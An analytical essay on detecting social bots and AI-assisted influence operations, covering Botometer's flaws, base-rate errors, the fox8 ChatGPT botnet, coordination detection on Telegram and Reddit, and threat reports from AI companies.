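1. The program downloaded the account's public profile, along with hundreds of posts by the account or mentioning it.
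2. It converted these into more than 1,000 numbers, called features, such as the account's age, the length of its screen name, the timing of its posts, and how many nouns and verbs they contained.
3. A random forest evaluated the features. This is a large set of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions (such as "is the account less than 60 days old?") learned from the labelled accounts. Each tree voted "bot" or "human".
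4. The votes produced a score from 0 to 1, which the website later showed on a scale from 0 to 5. A high score meant that the account resembled the bots in the training data.
5. Anyone who wanted a yes-or-no answer chose a threshold, often 0.5, and counted every account above it as a bot.

The score depended on the quality of the labels. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), four volunteers labelled part of the training data by hand. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) report in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* that by 2019 the data contained 57,155 "bots" and 30,853 "humans". The largest group of accounts labelled as bots came from a study of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010. That study called them "content polluters" and did not claim that they were automated.

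A Botometer score of 0.76 did not mean a 76% chance that the account was a bot. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the scale assumed that about half of all accounts were bots. From version 3, Botometer also gave a "complete automation probability", which used Bayes' rule and assumed 15% bots. In simplified form, the calculation multiplies the odds implied by the score by 0.15/0.85. A score of 0.5 then becomes a probability of 15%, and 0.76 becomes 36%. If only 1% of accounts were bots, even a score of 0.95 would give a probability of 16%.

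According to *Botometer V4*, an announcement from CNetS, the Indiana research centre behind the tool, version 4 redefined this number as the probability that an account with a given score or higher is automated. Because this is an average over all those accounts, one that only just reaches the score is usually less likely to be a bot than the number suggests.

Botometer lost its supply of new accounts when Twitter closed free access to its data. *Botometer X Python API*, from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, says that the version released in June 2024 returns stored scores based on data from before June 2023. An account opened in 2025 therefore has no stored score. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* says that users can still calculate new scores if they provide the data themselves.

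### The threshold and the share of bots

A typical study collected the accounts that had posted about some topic, scored them, and reported the share above a threshold as the share of bots. The thresholds varied widely. A Pew Research Center study used 0.43, and Keller and Klinger's study of German party followers used 0.76, according to *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020). *On the Stability of BotHunter Scores* (Ng, Robertson and Carley, 2021) recommended 0.70 for BotHunter, a similar program from Carnegie Mellon University.

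Gallwitz and Kreil argue that this method is circular. An ideal classifier calls an account a bot when

p × P(x | bot) > (1 − p) × P(x | human)

where x stands for the account's features, P(x | bot) and P(x | human) for how common those features are among bots and humans, and p for the share of accounts that are bots. Lowering the threshold has the same effect as assuming a larger p. Researchers who expect many bots will choose a low threshold and find many, but p is the number they set out to measure.

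Gallwitz and Kreil are right about raw counts, but they go too far in concluding that there is little hope of using such tools to measure prevalence. Researchers can fix a threshold, measure its hit and false-alarm rates on accounts known to be bots or humans, and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction, which doesn't require knowing the prevalence in advance. The difficulty is finding enough known accounts that resemble the ones under study.

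#### The German party followers

Keller and Klinger reported that the share of social bots among the followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil scored 521,991 followers of the same parties. At Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76, 51.8% were classified as bots, and at the usual threshold of 0.5, 67% were. Gallwitz and Kreil saw no reason to think the followers had changed so much in 20 months.

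They then took every 2,500th account from the list of 270,572 supposed bots and examined these 109 accounts by hand. None was a social bot, by which they meant an automated account that poses as a person to manipulate opinion. One, for example, belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help. More than 20% had posted only once, and many others had been inactive for months or years.

Gallwitz and Kreil infer that the best estimate of the number of social bots among the followers is zero. But they found none in a check of only 109 flagged accounts, so at 95% confidence up to 2.7% of all flagged accounts, or about 7,300, could still be social bots. They also did not inspect any accounts that Botometer had rated human. Their check is therefore strong evidence that most of the flags were wrong, but much weaker evidence that there were no bots among the followers.

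Gallwitz and Kreil's second check avoided some of these problems because it covered accounts that had posted about vaccines, so none were completely silent. Dunn and colleagues had studied these accounts, counted 197,971 bots and shared their list. Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 accounts from the list, but 11 no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, 116 showed no sign of automation and five were harmless bots, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs. Even if all 11 missing accounts had been bots, 88% of the flags in the sample would have been wrong.

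Gallwitz and Kreil also cite a study of the debate about masks in which other researchers checked 500 accounts by hand and found no bots. Botometer had flagged 29 accounts.

### Tests on accounts whose nature was known

Some tests used accounts known to belong to real people. In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer classed 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots at a threshold of 0.5. In May 2019, it misclassified only 0.4% of them, but it still classed 12% of Nobel laureates and 35.9% of the staff of a German news agency as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had meanwhile added the Congress accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the improvement shows little about how Botometer performs on accounts it has not seen.

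In a more systematic test, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected Botometer scores every day for three months in 2019 for German and American politicians, openly declared bots, and accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. Botometer separated bots from American politicians with an AUC of 0.93, but from German politicians with an AUC of 0.77. The declared bots made the test easy because they often disclosed in their profiles that they were bots, which a covert account would try to hide.

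They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots and applied Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76. The table shows the hit rate and the share of flags that were correct. The last three columns follow from those two.

| Accounts | Hit rate | Correct flags | False-alarm rate | Flagged if 15% are bots | Flagged if none are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 59% | 2.5% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| German politicians and bots | 10% | 24% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 5.6% |

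In the second row, a population with 15% bots and one with none would produce almost the same number of flagged accounts. The high threshold, meant to be cautious, missed 90% of the bots, and three out of four of the accounts it flagged were still not bots.

The scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27.2% of the declared bots in the main list had scores both above and below 0.76, as did 7.4% of the German politicians. A study that scored these accounts on a different day would have classified some of them differently.

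### Benchmarks that a single question can solve

Botometer's competitors often reported near-perfect accuracy on public collections of labelled accounts. To test whether this required sophisticated methods, Hays and colleagues trained decision trees that used at most four yes-or-no questions about each account, and compared them with the best published detector for each collection.

On one popular collection, a single question identified bots with 98% accuracy, two points below a neural network. One version of the question was whether the account had used the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier study of natural disasters, which had contacted people who tweeted that word. On another collection, asking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, because the collection's makers had started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts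 as human. Simple decision trees came within about ten points of the complex detectors' accuracy, wherever that was available, on eight of the nine collections with a published comparison.

To test whether bot detection learned from some collections of accounts works on others, Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all but one collection and tested them on the one left out. In six of ten tests, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of bots and humans correctly identified) was between 0.52 and 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The classifiers did best on collections that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data, because they had mostly learned how each collection was made.

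A detector of AI text can fail in the same way if all its AI examples come from one prompt.

### What the defenders answer

Cresci and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's developers, reply that the critics tested it unfairly. They define a bot as any account that is at least partly automated, whatever its purpose. That definition includes a news agency's automatic feed and a party branch's Twitter account that automatically republishes its Facebook posts. An evaluator who requires a bot to be deceptive will count both as false alarms if Botometer flags them. Cresci and colleagues also object that politicians and Nobel laureates are a poor sample of Twitter users, and that teams with special software often run such accounts.

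They object that, in the German replication, Gallwitz and Kreil used a different version of the model on different accounts, inspected only 0.04% of them, and ignored suspended accounts. They also reject the suggestion that most researchers knew their "bots" were people, because Gallwitz and Kreil offer only their own impression as evidence.

Botometer's defenders and critics largely agree on good practice. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that Botometer's website warned users against arbitrary thresholds. Cresci and colleagues recommend trying several thresholds and always checking some of the results by hand. *Social Bots* (2023), a practical guide, says that the most accurate approach is to label a batch of accounts from the population under study and train a program on them. Many researchers who used Botometer followed neither recommendation, which is a fault of their studies more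 than of Botometer.

The defenders also point to successes. Platforms used some detectors to remove large numbers of malicious accounts, and in other cases later removals largely matched what researchers had found. In 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned investors about stock manipulation on social media after researchers described the role of bots. Ferrara also cites independent tests in which an early version of Botometer caught 92 to 99% of the accounts in three collections of social spambots. But in the same tests it caught only 2.8% of the accounts from a much larger botnet and 7.7% of those that another detection program, DeBot, had flagged as bots.

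#### Which criticisms remain

The reply refutes the claim that all research on social bots is worthless, and it shows that 51.8% and 9.9% do not measure the same thing. But if a new version of the program can change the count fivefold, neither number reliably measures how many bots followed the parties.

The dispute over definitions explains only some of the errors. Of the 109 accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected, at least eight had posted through another app or site, so a defender could call them partly automated. But a person who posted once is not a bot under any definition. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found possible automation in only one.

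The objection that the sample was only 0.04% of the total is weak, because a sample's precision depends on how many accounts it contains, not on their share of the total. The objection about suspended accounts is stronger, but the calculation for the vaccine study shows that it can't justify most of the flags.

The defenders object that Hays and colleagues' use of verified status was unfair because the makers of the collection had used it to assign labels. That is largely what Hays and colleagues wanted to show, since a complex detector can exploit the same clue without anyone noticing. The defenders are right, however, that the experiment covered only programs that learn from labelled accounts. It did not test coordination detection, which compares accounts with one another.

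### Measuring prevalence with a random sample

*The Rise of Social Bots* (2014), co-written by Botometer's developers, said that nobody knew how many social bots there were. Hays and colleagues recount that in 2022, when Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter, the company claimed that less than 5% of its monetizable users were bots, and Musk said the share was much higher.

A platform can estimate the share of its accounts that are false by drawing accounts at random and having trained reviewers examine each one. If reviewers examine 1,000 accounts and judge 40 to be false, the estimate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.9% to 5.4%. That doesn't establish that the share is below 5%. If they examine 9,000 accounts and again judge 4% to be false, the interval narrows to between 3.6% and 4.4%. These intervals would be almost the same whether the platform had ten million users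 or 300 million.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers catch 30% of false accounts and wrongly flag 1% of real ones, a platform with 10% false accounts will report 3.9%. The more convincing the false accounts are, the lower the reported share. A platform should therefore mix accounts of known origin into the sample to measure both error rates. Outsiders can't easily do this review, because they lack login records and often can't draw a random sample of users.

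A claim about how common bots are also has to match the population that was measured. Twitter's figure covered monetizable users. Ferrara concludes from seven studies that between 9% and 21% of accounts engage in some kind of spam activity, but most of those studies covered people discussing an election or another contested subject. Bots' share of posts can also differ from their share of accounts. In one of the studies, 21.1% of the accounts were classified as bots, and they produced 30.6% of the tweets.

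Several of the studies used Botometer and could share its errors, so their similar results may not be the sign of reliability that Ferrara takes them for. The best-known estimate, that 9 to 15% of active English-speaking Twitter accounts are bots, comes from a 2017 study by Botometer's developers, who measured a false-alarm rate of 15% on their labelled accounts. At that rate, the program would flag 15% of accounts on a platform without any bots. The labelled accounts may have been unusually hard to classify, in which case the rate on Twitter as a whole was lower. Botometer later used the estimate's upper figure, 15%, as the assumed share of bots when it calculated the probability that an account was a bot.

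### The fox8 botnet

Gallwitz and Kreil wrote that they had yet to see one credible malicious social bot. A year later, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT. The accounts posed as people, with selfies stolen from other sites. They mostly promoted cryptocurrency and suspicious websites, so they may not meet Gallwitz and Kreil's definition, which requires an attempt to manipulate public opinion.

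The operator exposed the network by carelessly letting some accounts post ChatGPT's refusals to follow instructions. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of these accounts by hand, and 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Among the others, they noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, and collected every account that did so.

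Botometer rated almost all of the fox8 accounts as human. Its training data predated ChatGPT, and each account looked ordinary by itself, with a mix of posts, replies and reposts. Yang and Menczer say that even human experts could not easily tell what the accounts were by looking at them one at a time.

#### From the test set to random accounts

Yang and Menczer next tried a detector for AI text that OpenAI offered at the time. It scored each tweet from 0 to 100, and they averaged the scores for each account. For comparison, they used 1,140 human accounts from research collections whose tweets were written years before ChatGPT. The bots averaged 57.7 and the humans 48.6. A threshold of 52.7 best separated the two groups, with an F1 score of 0.84.

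Despite that F1 score, the threshold has a serious weakness, because it probably flags many humans as bots. The humans' scores varied much more than the bots', with standard deviations of 9.7 and 2.6. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, the threshold caught about 97% of the bots but also flagged about 34% of the humans. With equal numbers of bots and humans, these rates give an F1 of 0.84, while flagging everyone would give 0.67.

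Yang and Menczer then applied the same threshold to randomly chosen Twitter accounts from May 2023. Of the 3,870 accounts they could access, only 1,986 had posted at least one suitable English tweet. The detector flagged 815 of these, or 41%, although they believed that AI-run accounts were still rare. A false-alarm rate of 34% would alone have produced about 670 flags. Some of the rest came from accounts with only one or two very short tweets, since even "thank you" and "amen" scored over 60. Yang and Menczer examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that seemed suspicious.

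If 1% of the accounts had been AI-run, about 97% of flags would have been wrong, even at the false-alarm rate from the test set. An F1 score computed on an even mix of AI-run and human accounts does not reflect this. The fox8 accounts are also unusually easy to find, since the search would have missed accounts whose operators filtered out refusal messages.

### Account-level detection in 2025 and 2026

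Researchers still lack a dependable way to recognise an AI-run account by looking at that account alone. Cresci and colleagues warn that AI-powered bots evade existing detectors, and that the loss of free data makes it hard to collect new examples for training detectors. European law now requires large platforms to give researchers some access, but Cresci and colleagues describe the application process as strict and opaque. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, still treats concealment techniques and flawed study methods as important problems.

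Developers continue to build new detectors. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) cites one from 2024 that combines an account's connections with a language model's analysis of its text, and another from 2025 that allows for uncertainty. High scores on the old collections would not show that these detectors can recognise AI-run accounts, for the reasons Hays and colleagues give.

The DartPost experiment offers better evidence because the researchers knew who ran every account. Together, the retrained detectors caught 54 of the 80 bots and wrongly flagged 11 people. If those 11 came from the 86 active participants, the false-alarm rate was about 13%, and on a platform with 1% bots, only one in 20 flagged accounts would be a bot. The bots in the experiment may not have used a language model, so accounts that do could be easier or harder to detect.

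AI text detectors have improved more clearly. In 2023, GPTZero gave even the fox8 accounts' refusal messages scores near zero. In the 2026 test on transcripts of Turing tests, it picked out the human conversation in 89.4% of pairs. The two tests used different kinds of text, so they don't show how well GPTZero would do on tweets today.

An account's full history contains more evidence than a single post, but joining the posts into one text may not help. When Yang and Menczer did this with each fox8 account's tweets, OpenAI's detector rated most of the combined texts as human-written. Scoring the tweets separately and averaging the scores worked better. Researchers who judge accounts by their text should test both methods on accounts from the same platform that are already known to be human or automated.

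A claim that AI-run accounts "evade bot detection" should therefore name the detection program, its version, the date and the threshold. Evading Botometer is little evidence that an account would evade a recent text detector, and evading either does not show what a platform could find with its login records.

### The same errors with human judges

Participants asked whether an account is "a bot" may disagree about what the word means as much as Botometer's developers and critics did. Suppose a retired teacher opposes a tram line and has ChatGPT write every comment. One participant might answer "bot" because a machine wrote the text, while another might answer "human" because a real resident holds the opinion. Researchers should ask separately who wrote the posts and who runs the account, and score each answer against its own ground truth.

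Kenny and colleagues took their labels from detection programs, so participants could lose points for correct answers when the programs were wrong. Wrong labels can also make an AI seem more convincing than it is. Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which gives a d′ of 1.68. If a fifth of the supposedly human accounts are actually AI-run, the measured false-alarm rate rises to 32% and d′ falls to 1.31. Researchers need records of who ran each account, such as their own logs, because another judge's opinion can be wrong in the same way.

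Some earlier studies used unrepresentative human accounts. Members of Congress were a poor test of Botometer, and the journalists and politicians in the imitation Twitter feed were a poor comparison for artificial profiles. The fox8 accounts wrote about cryptocurrency in 2023, while the humans in the test set had written years earlier about other things, so a judge could learn to separate the two by topic or date. The human accounts should come from the same forum and period as the AI accounts and include quiet users as well as active ones.

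When several people judge the same account, researchers must decide how many have to say "AI" before the account counts as detected. Suppose five independent judges see each account and say "AI" at the rates Yan and colleagues measured for undisclosed teammates, 32% for AI and 28% for humans. If one accusation is enough, only 15% of AI accounts pass. If a majority is required, 81% pass. A researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the verdicts could report either number. The gap between AI and humans changes much less, since 19% of humans pass under the first rule and 86% under the second. Researchers should fix the rule before collecting data, or choose it on one set of accounts and test it on another.

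## Detecting coordinated networks, and where known cases come from

Even a perfect judge of single accounts would miss part of a covert operation. Operators often have people write some posts and software write others, so whether a human or a machine is writing can vary between accounts, or from day to day on one account. An account that looks ordinary by itself can also belong to a network that looks unusual as a whole, as the fox8 accounts did.

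Investigators therefore turned from single accounts to groups. Coordination detection looks for accounts too similar to be independent, and it does not require knowing who or what wrote the posts. Platforms also act on groups. Meta, according to its *Security* page, removes a hostile network as a whole because piecemeal removal makes it easier for the operators to return.

Similar behaviour across accounts does not prove deception. A residents' association that emails its members a link and a template letter about a tram line can produce dozens of near-identical posts within an hour. A detector can only flag suspicious accounts, and an investigator still has to show that somebody is hiding who runs them.

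### How a similarity network works

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, compared five common signals on Telegram, a messaging service whose public channels broadcast to subscribers. They defined a match between two channels as follows:

- **Repeated text:** both post the same wording within an hour.
- **Shared links:** both post the same web address within an hour.
- **Timing:** both post in the same two-minute windows more often than their activity levels predict.
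- **Similar wording:** both publish posts within six hours that have many words and word pairs in common.
- **Similar meaning:** both publish posts within six hours that a program places close together in meaning. The program turns each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar numbers to a Russian sentence and its English translation.

For most of these signals, the next step is to count the matching posts for every pair of channels and adjust for how much each channel publishes. If channels i and j have c matches and published nᵢ and nⱼ posts, the strength of the tie between them is

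w = c / √(nᵢ × nⱼ)

Suppose two of the tram accounts wrote 50 posts each and have 20 matches. Their tie is 20/50, or 0.4. Two news outlets with 2,000 posts each and 100 matches have a tie of 0.05, although they have five times as many matches. In early tests without this adjustment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that large news channels outranked the campaigns they were looking for, because outlets that cover the same events inevitably publish similar posts.

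The ties form a network, and each channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. A tram account with ties of 0.4 to all the others would score 2.0. Investigators start with the highest-scoring channels.

### Inserting campaigns into real Telegram data

To test the detectors, Antonakaki and Ioannidis needed campaigns whose members they knew for certain. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel. They then had an open language model, Qwen2.5-72B, write 20 kinds of campaign, and added these to the data. They posted nothing on Telegram, and every claim in the campaigns was fictional, such as a story about an invented relief group diverting aid.

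Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most campaigns, it also published four posts a day that pushed the campaign's claim. The researchers generated every campaign three times and averaged the results. The table gives each detector's AUC for separating campaign channels from real ones, where 0.5 is chance. Campaigns in the table have ten channels unless noted otherwise.

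| Campaign | Repeated text | Shared links | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Same, no link, only five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
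| English and Russian, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Personas, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The detectors for repeated text, shared links and timing each measure one behaviour, and they perform near or below chance when a campaign lacks that behaviour. Scores below 0.5 for repeated text probably arise because real channels sometimes copy one another, while the reworded campaigns hardly ever did. Reporting that coordination detection found nothing therefore means little without naming the signals tested.

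Comparing meaning worked far better, separating every campaign with four posts a day almost perfectly from the real channels, including campaigns that mixed two languages. But in those campaigns, four of a channel's 14 daily posts, or 29%, repeated claims that the other members were also making, which is rare among independent channels. In the quiet campaigns, the share was one in 11, and the AUC fell. For the quiet campaign with personas, comparing meaning had no advantage over comparing words.

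Detecting real networks may be harder, because operators can use old accounts with long histories, whereas these channels had existed for only two weeks. It may also be easier, because operators make mistakes that a generated campaign does not, such as registering all their accounts on the same day.

#### A high AUC and a poor list of suspects

Despite the high AUC of 0.94, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that on average only one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to that campaign. For the quiet campaign with personas, whose AUC was 0.87, the average was 0.3, or one channel in three lists of ten.

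An AUC of 0.94 means that a campaign channel outscores 94% of real channels on average, so about 6% of real channels score higher. With 195 real channels, that is about 12, enough to fill the top ten. On a platform with 100,000 channels, it would be about 6,000. The AUC stays the same as the number of real channels grows, but the list of suspects becomes less accurate, for the same reason that rarity lowers the positive predictive value. Researchers should also report how many of the top 10 or top 100 suspects are campaign channels, in a population of realistic size.

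#### Who gets flagged by mistake

The meaning detector had to flag 16.6% of the real channels to catch 80% of the channels in the quiet campaign with personas. With 195 real channels, that would be about 32 false alarms for eight correct flags. For the campaigns with four posts a day, the detector flagged at most 0.3% of real channels.

False alarms were more common for some kinds of channel than others. The detector flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of those compiling open-source intelligence and 27% of Iran-aligned channels. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the differences to aggregators that relay the same news agencies and to state-aligned outlets that repeat one another.

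The detector that compares words had a different pattern. During the war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Eight channels is a small sample, and neither pattern would necessarily recur elsewhere. But a platform that acted on these flags without checking them would punish some political communities much more than others. A single overall false-alarm rate would hide this difference, so a study should report the rate for each community.

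#### The same test inside a simulation

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation of this part of Telegram, the "twin" in their title. The language model played 100 of the channels and reacted to the real messages of 20 official and state-media channels. The simulation followed the daily rise and fall of posts about the conflict fairly well (a correlation of 0.86 with the real series), but it underestimated sudden shocks. On the first day of the war, posts about the conflict rose 2.2-fold in the simulation and 10.6-fold in reality.

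No detector worked on the simulated campaigns. The meaning detector had perfectly identified a reworded campaign in the real data, but its AUC on a simulated campaign of the same kind was about 0.6. Across the simulations, catching 80% of the members meant also flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

The main reason was that ordinary channels in the simulation already looked like a campaign, because one model had written all the posts in response to the same news. With no campaign present, the median similarity score was 0.14 for real channels and 6.1 for their simulated counterparts, about 40 times higher.

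The simulated campaign channels also published more cover posts, about 45 a day instead of ten, but this probably explains only a small part of the failure. The extra posts reduced the campaign's share of the channels' output to about 8%. That is close to the 9% in the quiet campaigns, and the detector still had an AUC of 0.87 or 0.94 for the quiet campaigns in the real data.

A detector that fails in a simulated network may therefore work on a real one. Researchers who use simulations should first check that the simulated ordinary accounts differ from one another as much as real accounts do. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real platforms could also become more uniform as more people write with AI, though they did not measure whether this is happening.

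The simulation also revealed false positives that real data would have hidden. When ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them began to repeat its claims in their own words, and the detector flagged some of these channels as members of the campaign. Likewise, someone persuaded by the campaign against the tram line may post much the same things as the campaign's accounts.

### Sequences of actions

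An account's behavior can also expose it, whatever it writes. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Beyond Content* on 11,965 ordinary Reddit users and 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Russian Internet Research Agency, all active between 2015 and 2018. They assessed each account separately, but looked for habits that members of one operation share.

Schneider and colleagues described each account's history as a series of situations and choices. For example, a user who has just received a reply that disagrees with them can start a new thread, comment on a post, answer another user or wait. With 12 situations and six possible actions, each account has a table of 72 probabilities, which the researchers call its behavioural policy. They estimated these tables in three ways, the simplest being to count how often the user chose each action in each situation. They then trained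 one classifier on the tables to separate the Russian accounts from ordinary ones, and a second on only the text of the posts.

In each run, the researchers paired every Russian account with an ordinary one that had a history of similar length. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two groups. The best version of the behavioural method reached 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for the text-based method. The gap was much larger for short histories, with simple counting scoring 91.4% and the text-based method 74.2% after only three actions. The Russian accounts often began with several new threads in quick succession, whereas new users more often start by replying to others.

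Of the Russian accounts, 50 mostly started threads, 31 mostly commented directly on posts, and 18 behaved more like ordinary users. The classifiers consistently classified three accounts as ordinary users. These three mostly replied to people, and their posts contained no clear sign of state influence. Schneider and colleagues suggest that they may have been cover profiles, or that Reddit may have flagged them by mistake.

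These scores come from samples in which half the accounts were Russian. If the errors are evenly split, a macro-F1 of 94.9% means that about 5% of each group is misclassified. Applied to all 12,064 users, such a classifier would catch about 94 of the 99 Russian accounts and wrongly flag about 600 others, so only about one in seven flagged accounts would be Russian.

The classifier was also trained and tested on accounts from a single operation, so it may have learned habits specific to one office in St Petersburg. People ran those accounts, and software that lets a language model choose its own actions could behave quite differently. The study shows that actions can identify members of a known operation, but not whether they can identify a new one.

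### Three sources of ground truth

Antonakaki and Ioannidis made their own campaigns, while Schneider and colleagues relied on a platform's list. AI companies are a third source of cases because they can see what operators ask their models to write.

| Source | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted campaigns | Every member and the origin of every post | Whether real operators behave the same way |
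| Platform takedowns | Accounts that the platform has linked, often through private data | Accounts it missed and, usually, who wrote the posts |
| Disclosures by AI companies | The prompts and the text that the model wrote | Text from other models or people, and much of what happened after posting |

Takedown lists can be incomplete and wrong. Reddit's list named 944 accounts, but Schneider and colleagues could retrieve no activity for 797 of them and too little to analyse for others, which left 99. A detector trained on those 99 learns to recognise the kinds of accounts Reddit was able to notice in 2017. If researchers test it on accounts from the same list, its hit rate won't show how well it detects accounts that Reddit missed.

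An AI company can establish that its model wrote a post by matching the post to the model's output, with more certainty than a reader or a detection program can offer. But such matches cover only part of an operation. When OpenAI investigated the supposed research institute in Israel, it started from AI-written social media posts and found a website whose articles had not come from its models. Of the 36 articles it sampled, 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. A researcher who labelled everything in this operation "AI" would mislabel much of it.

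### What exposed operations looked like

The companies' threat reports describe individual cases in detail. Many rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (activity within one community on a single platform) to six. Platforms publish such cases too, and Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has a chapter on AI-enabled influence operations.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The agency had Claude write new articles and rewrite real ones with a political slant, and the sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. About 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 commenting accounts promoted them. Anthropic found the operation while investigating influence campaigns in the region. The sites showed traditional signs of coordination.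 They shared hosting, and on one day in September 2025 they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement, and it rated the operation two on the scale.

Another case began with a lead from Meta. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who had ChatGPT write articles and Facebook posts about African politics. The Facebook pages did poorly, and the largest following OpenAI reports for any of them is about 3,000. The articles did better, and news websites in several African countries published them. Many appeared under the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin, but OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. Editors had apparently accepted an invented expert, though they were judging an article and a byline rather than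 an account that someone could question.

A third operation shows why engagement is a poor measure of passing as human. OpenAI linked it to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram. One prompt produced seven tweets, and six X accounts each posted one of them. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the AI origin of the text. View counts also include people who saw a post without considering who wrote it.

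The case in these reports that comes closest to a test of conversation is one that Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style, and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. This is striking because they already knew the activist, whereas the judges in most Turing tests talk to strangers. But nobody reports having asked the contacts, and Anthropic does not say how many grew suspicious.

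Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 accounts and reached tens of thousands of authentic accounts. That figure doesn't measure how many people thought the service's accounts were human.

### Why known cases cannot give a pass rate

Threat reports cover only operations that somebody has detected. Estimating how often operations stay hidden from these reports alone would therefore give zero, whatever the true rate.

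The known cases also differ from the unknown ones. Suppose that 100 operations are active, 80 careless and 20 careful, and that investigators expose half of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. The public record then contains 40 careless operations and one careful one. Of the 59 operations still hidden, 19 are careful, or about a third, but readers of the public record might conclude that AI-run operations are nearly always careless.

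The same bias affects findings of low engagement. Anthropic found little authentic engagement with most of the content it discovered, but it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low engagement doesn't show what they could have achieved with more time.

Finding an account through a tip or shared hosting does not show whether its readers thought it was human. The reports rarely include ordinary users' impressions, so they cannot be used to calculate a pass rate among readers.

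An operator's own records would avoid part of the problem because they include posts that no investigator found. OpenAI saw some such figures when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. According to one report, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. According to another, platforms had within days removed almost 200 of the accounts used against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI could not verify all of these claims, and without the total number of accounts, the survival rate cannot be calculated.

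### Estimating what investigators miss

#### Comparing independent routes

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic can be applied to two independent ways of finding operations, such as a platform's investigation and an AI company's. If they find n₁ and n₂ operations and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

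N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a platform finds 40 operations and an AI company finds 30, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. Together they have found 58, so about 42 remain hidden.

This assumes that being found by one route does not make an operation more likely to be found by the other. But the companies share leads. OpenAI opened its investigation of the African articles because of Meta, and Anthropic found an operation in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. Shared leads increase the overlap, which makes the estimated share of hidden operations too low. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a case that fits the assumption better, in which X seems to have suspended a group of linked accounts independently of OpenAI's assessment. For a usable estimate, companies would have to record what each had found before they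 exchanged any information.

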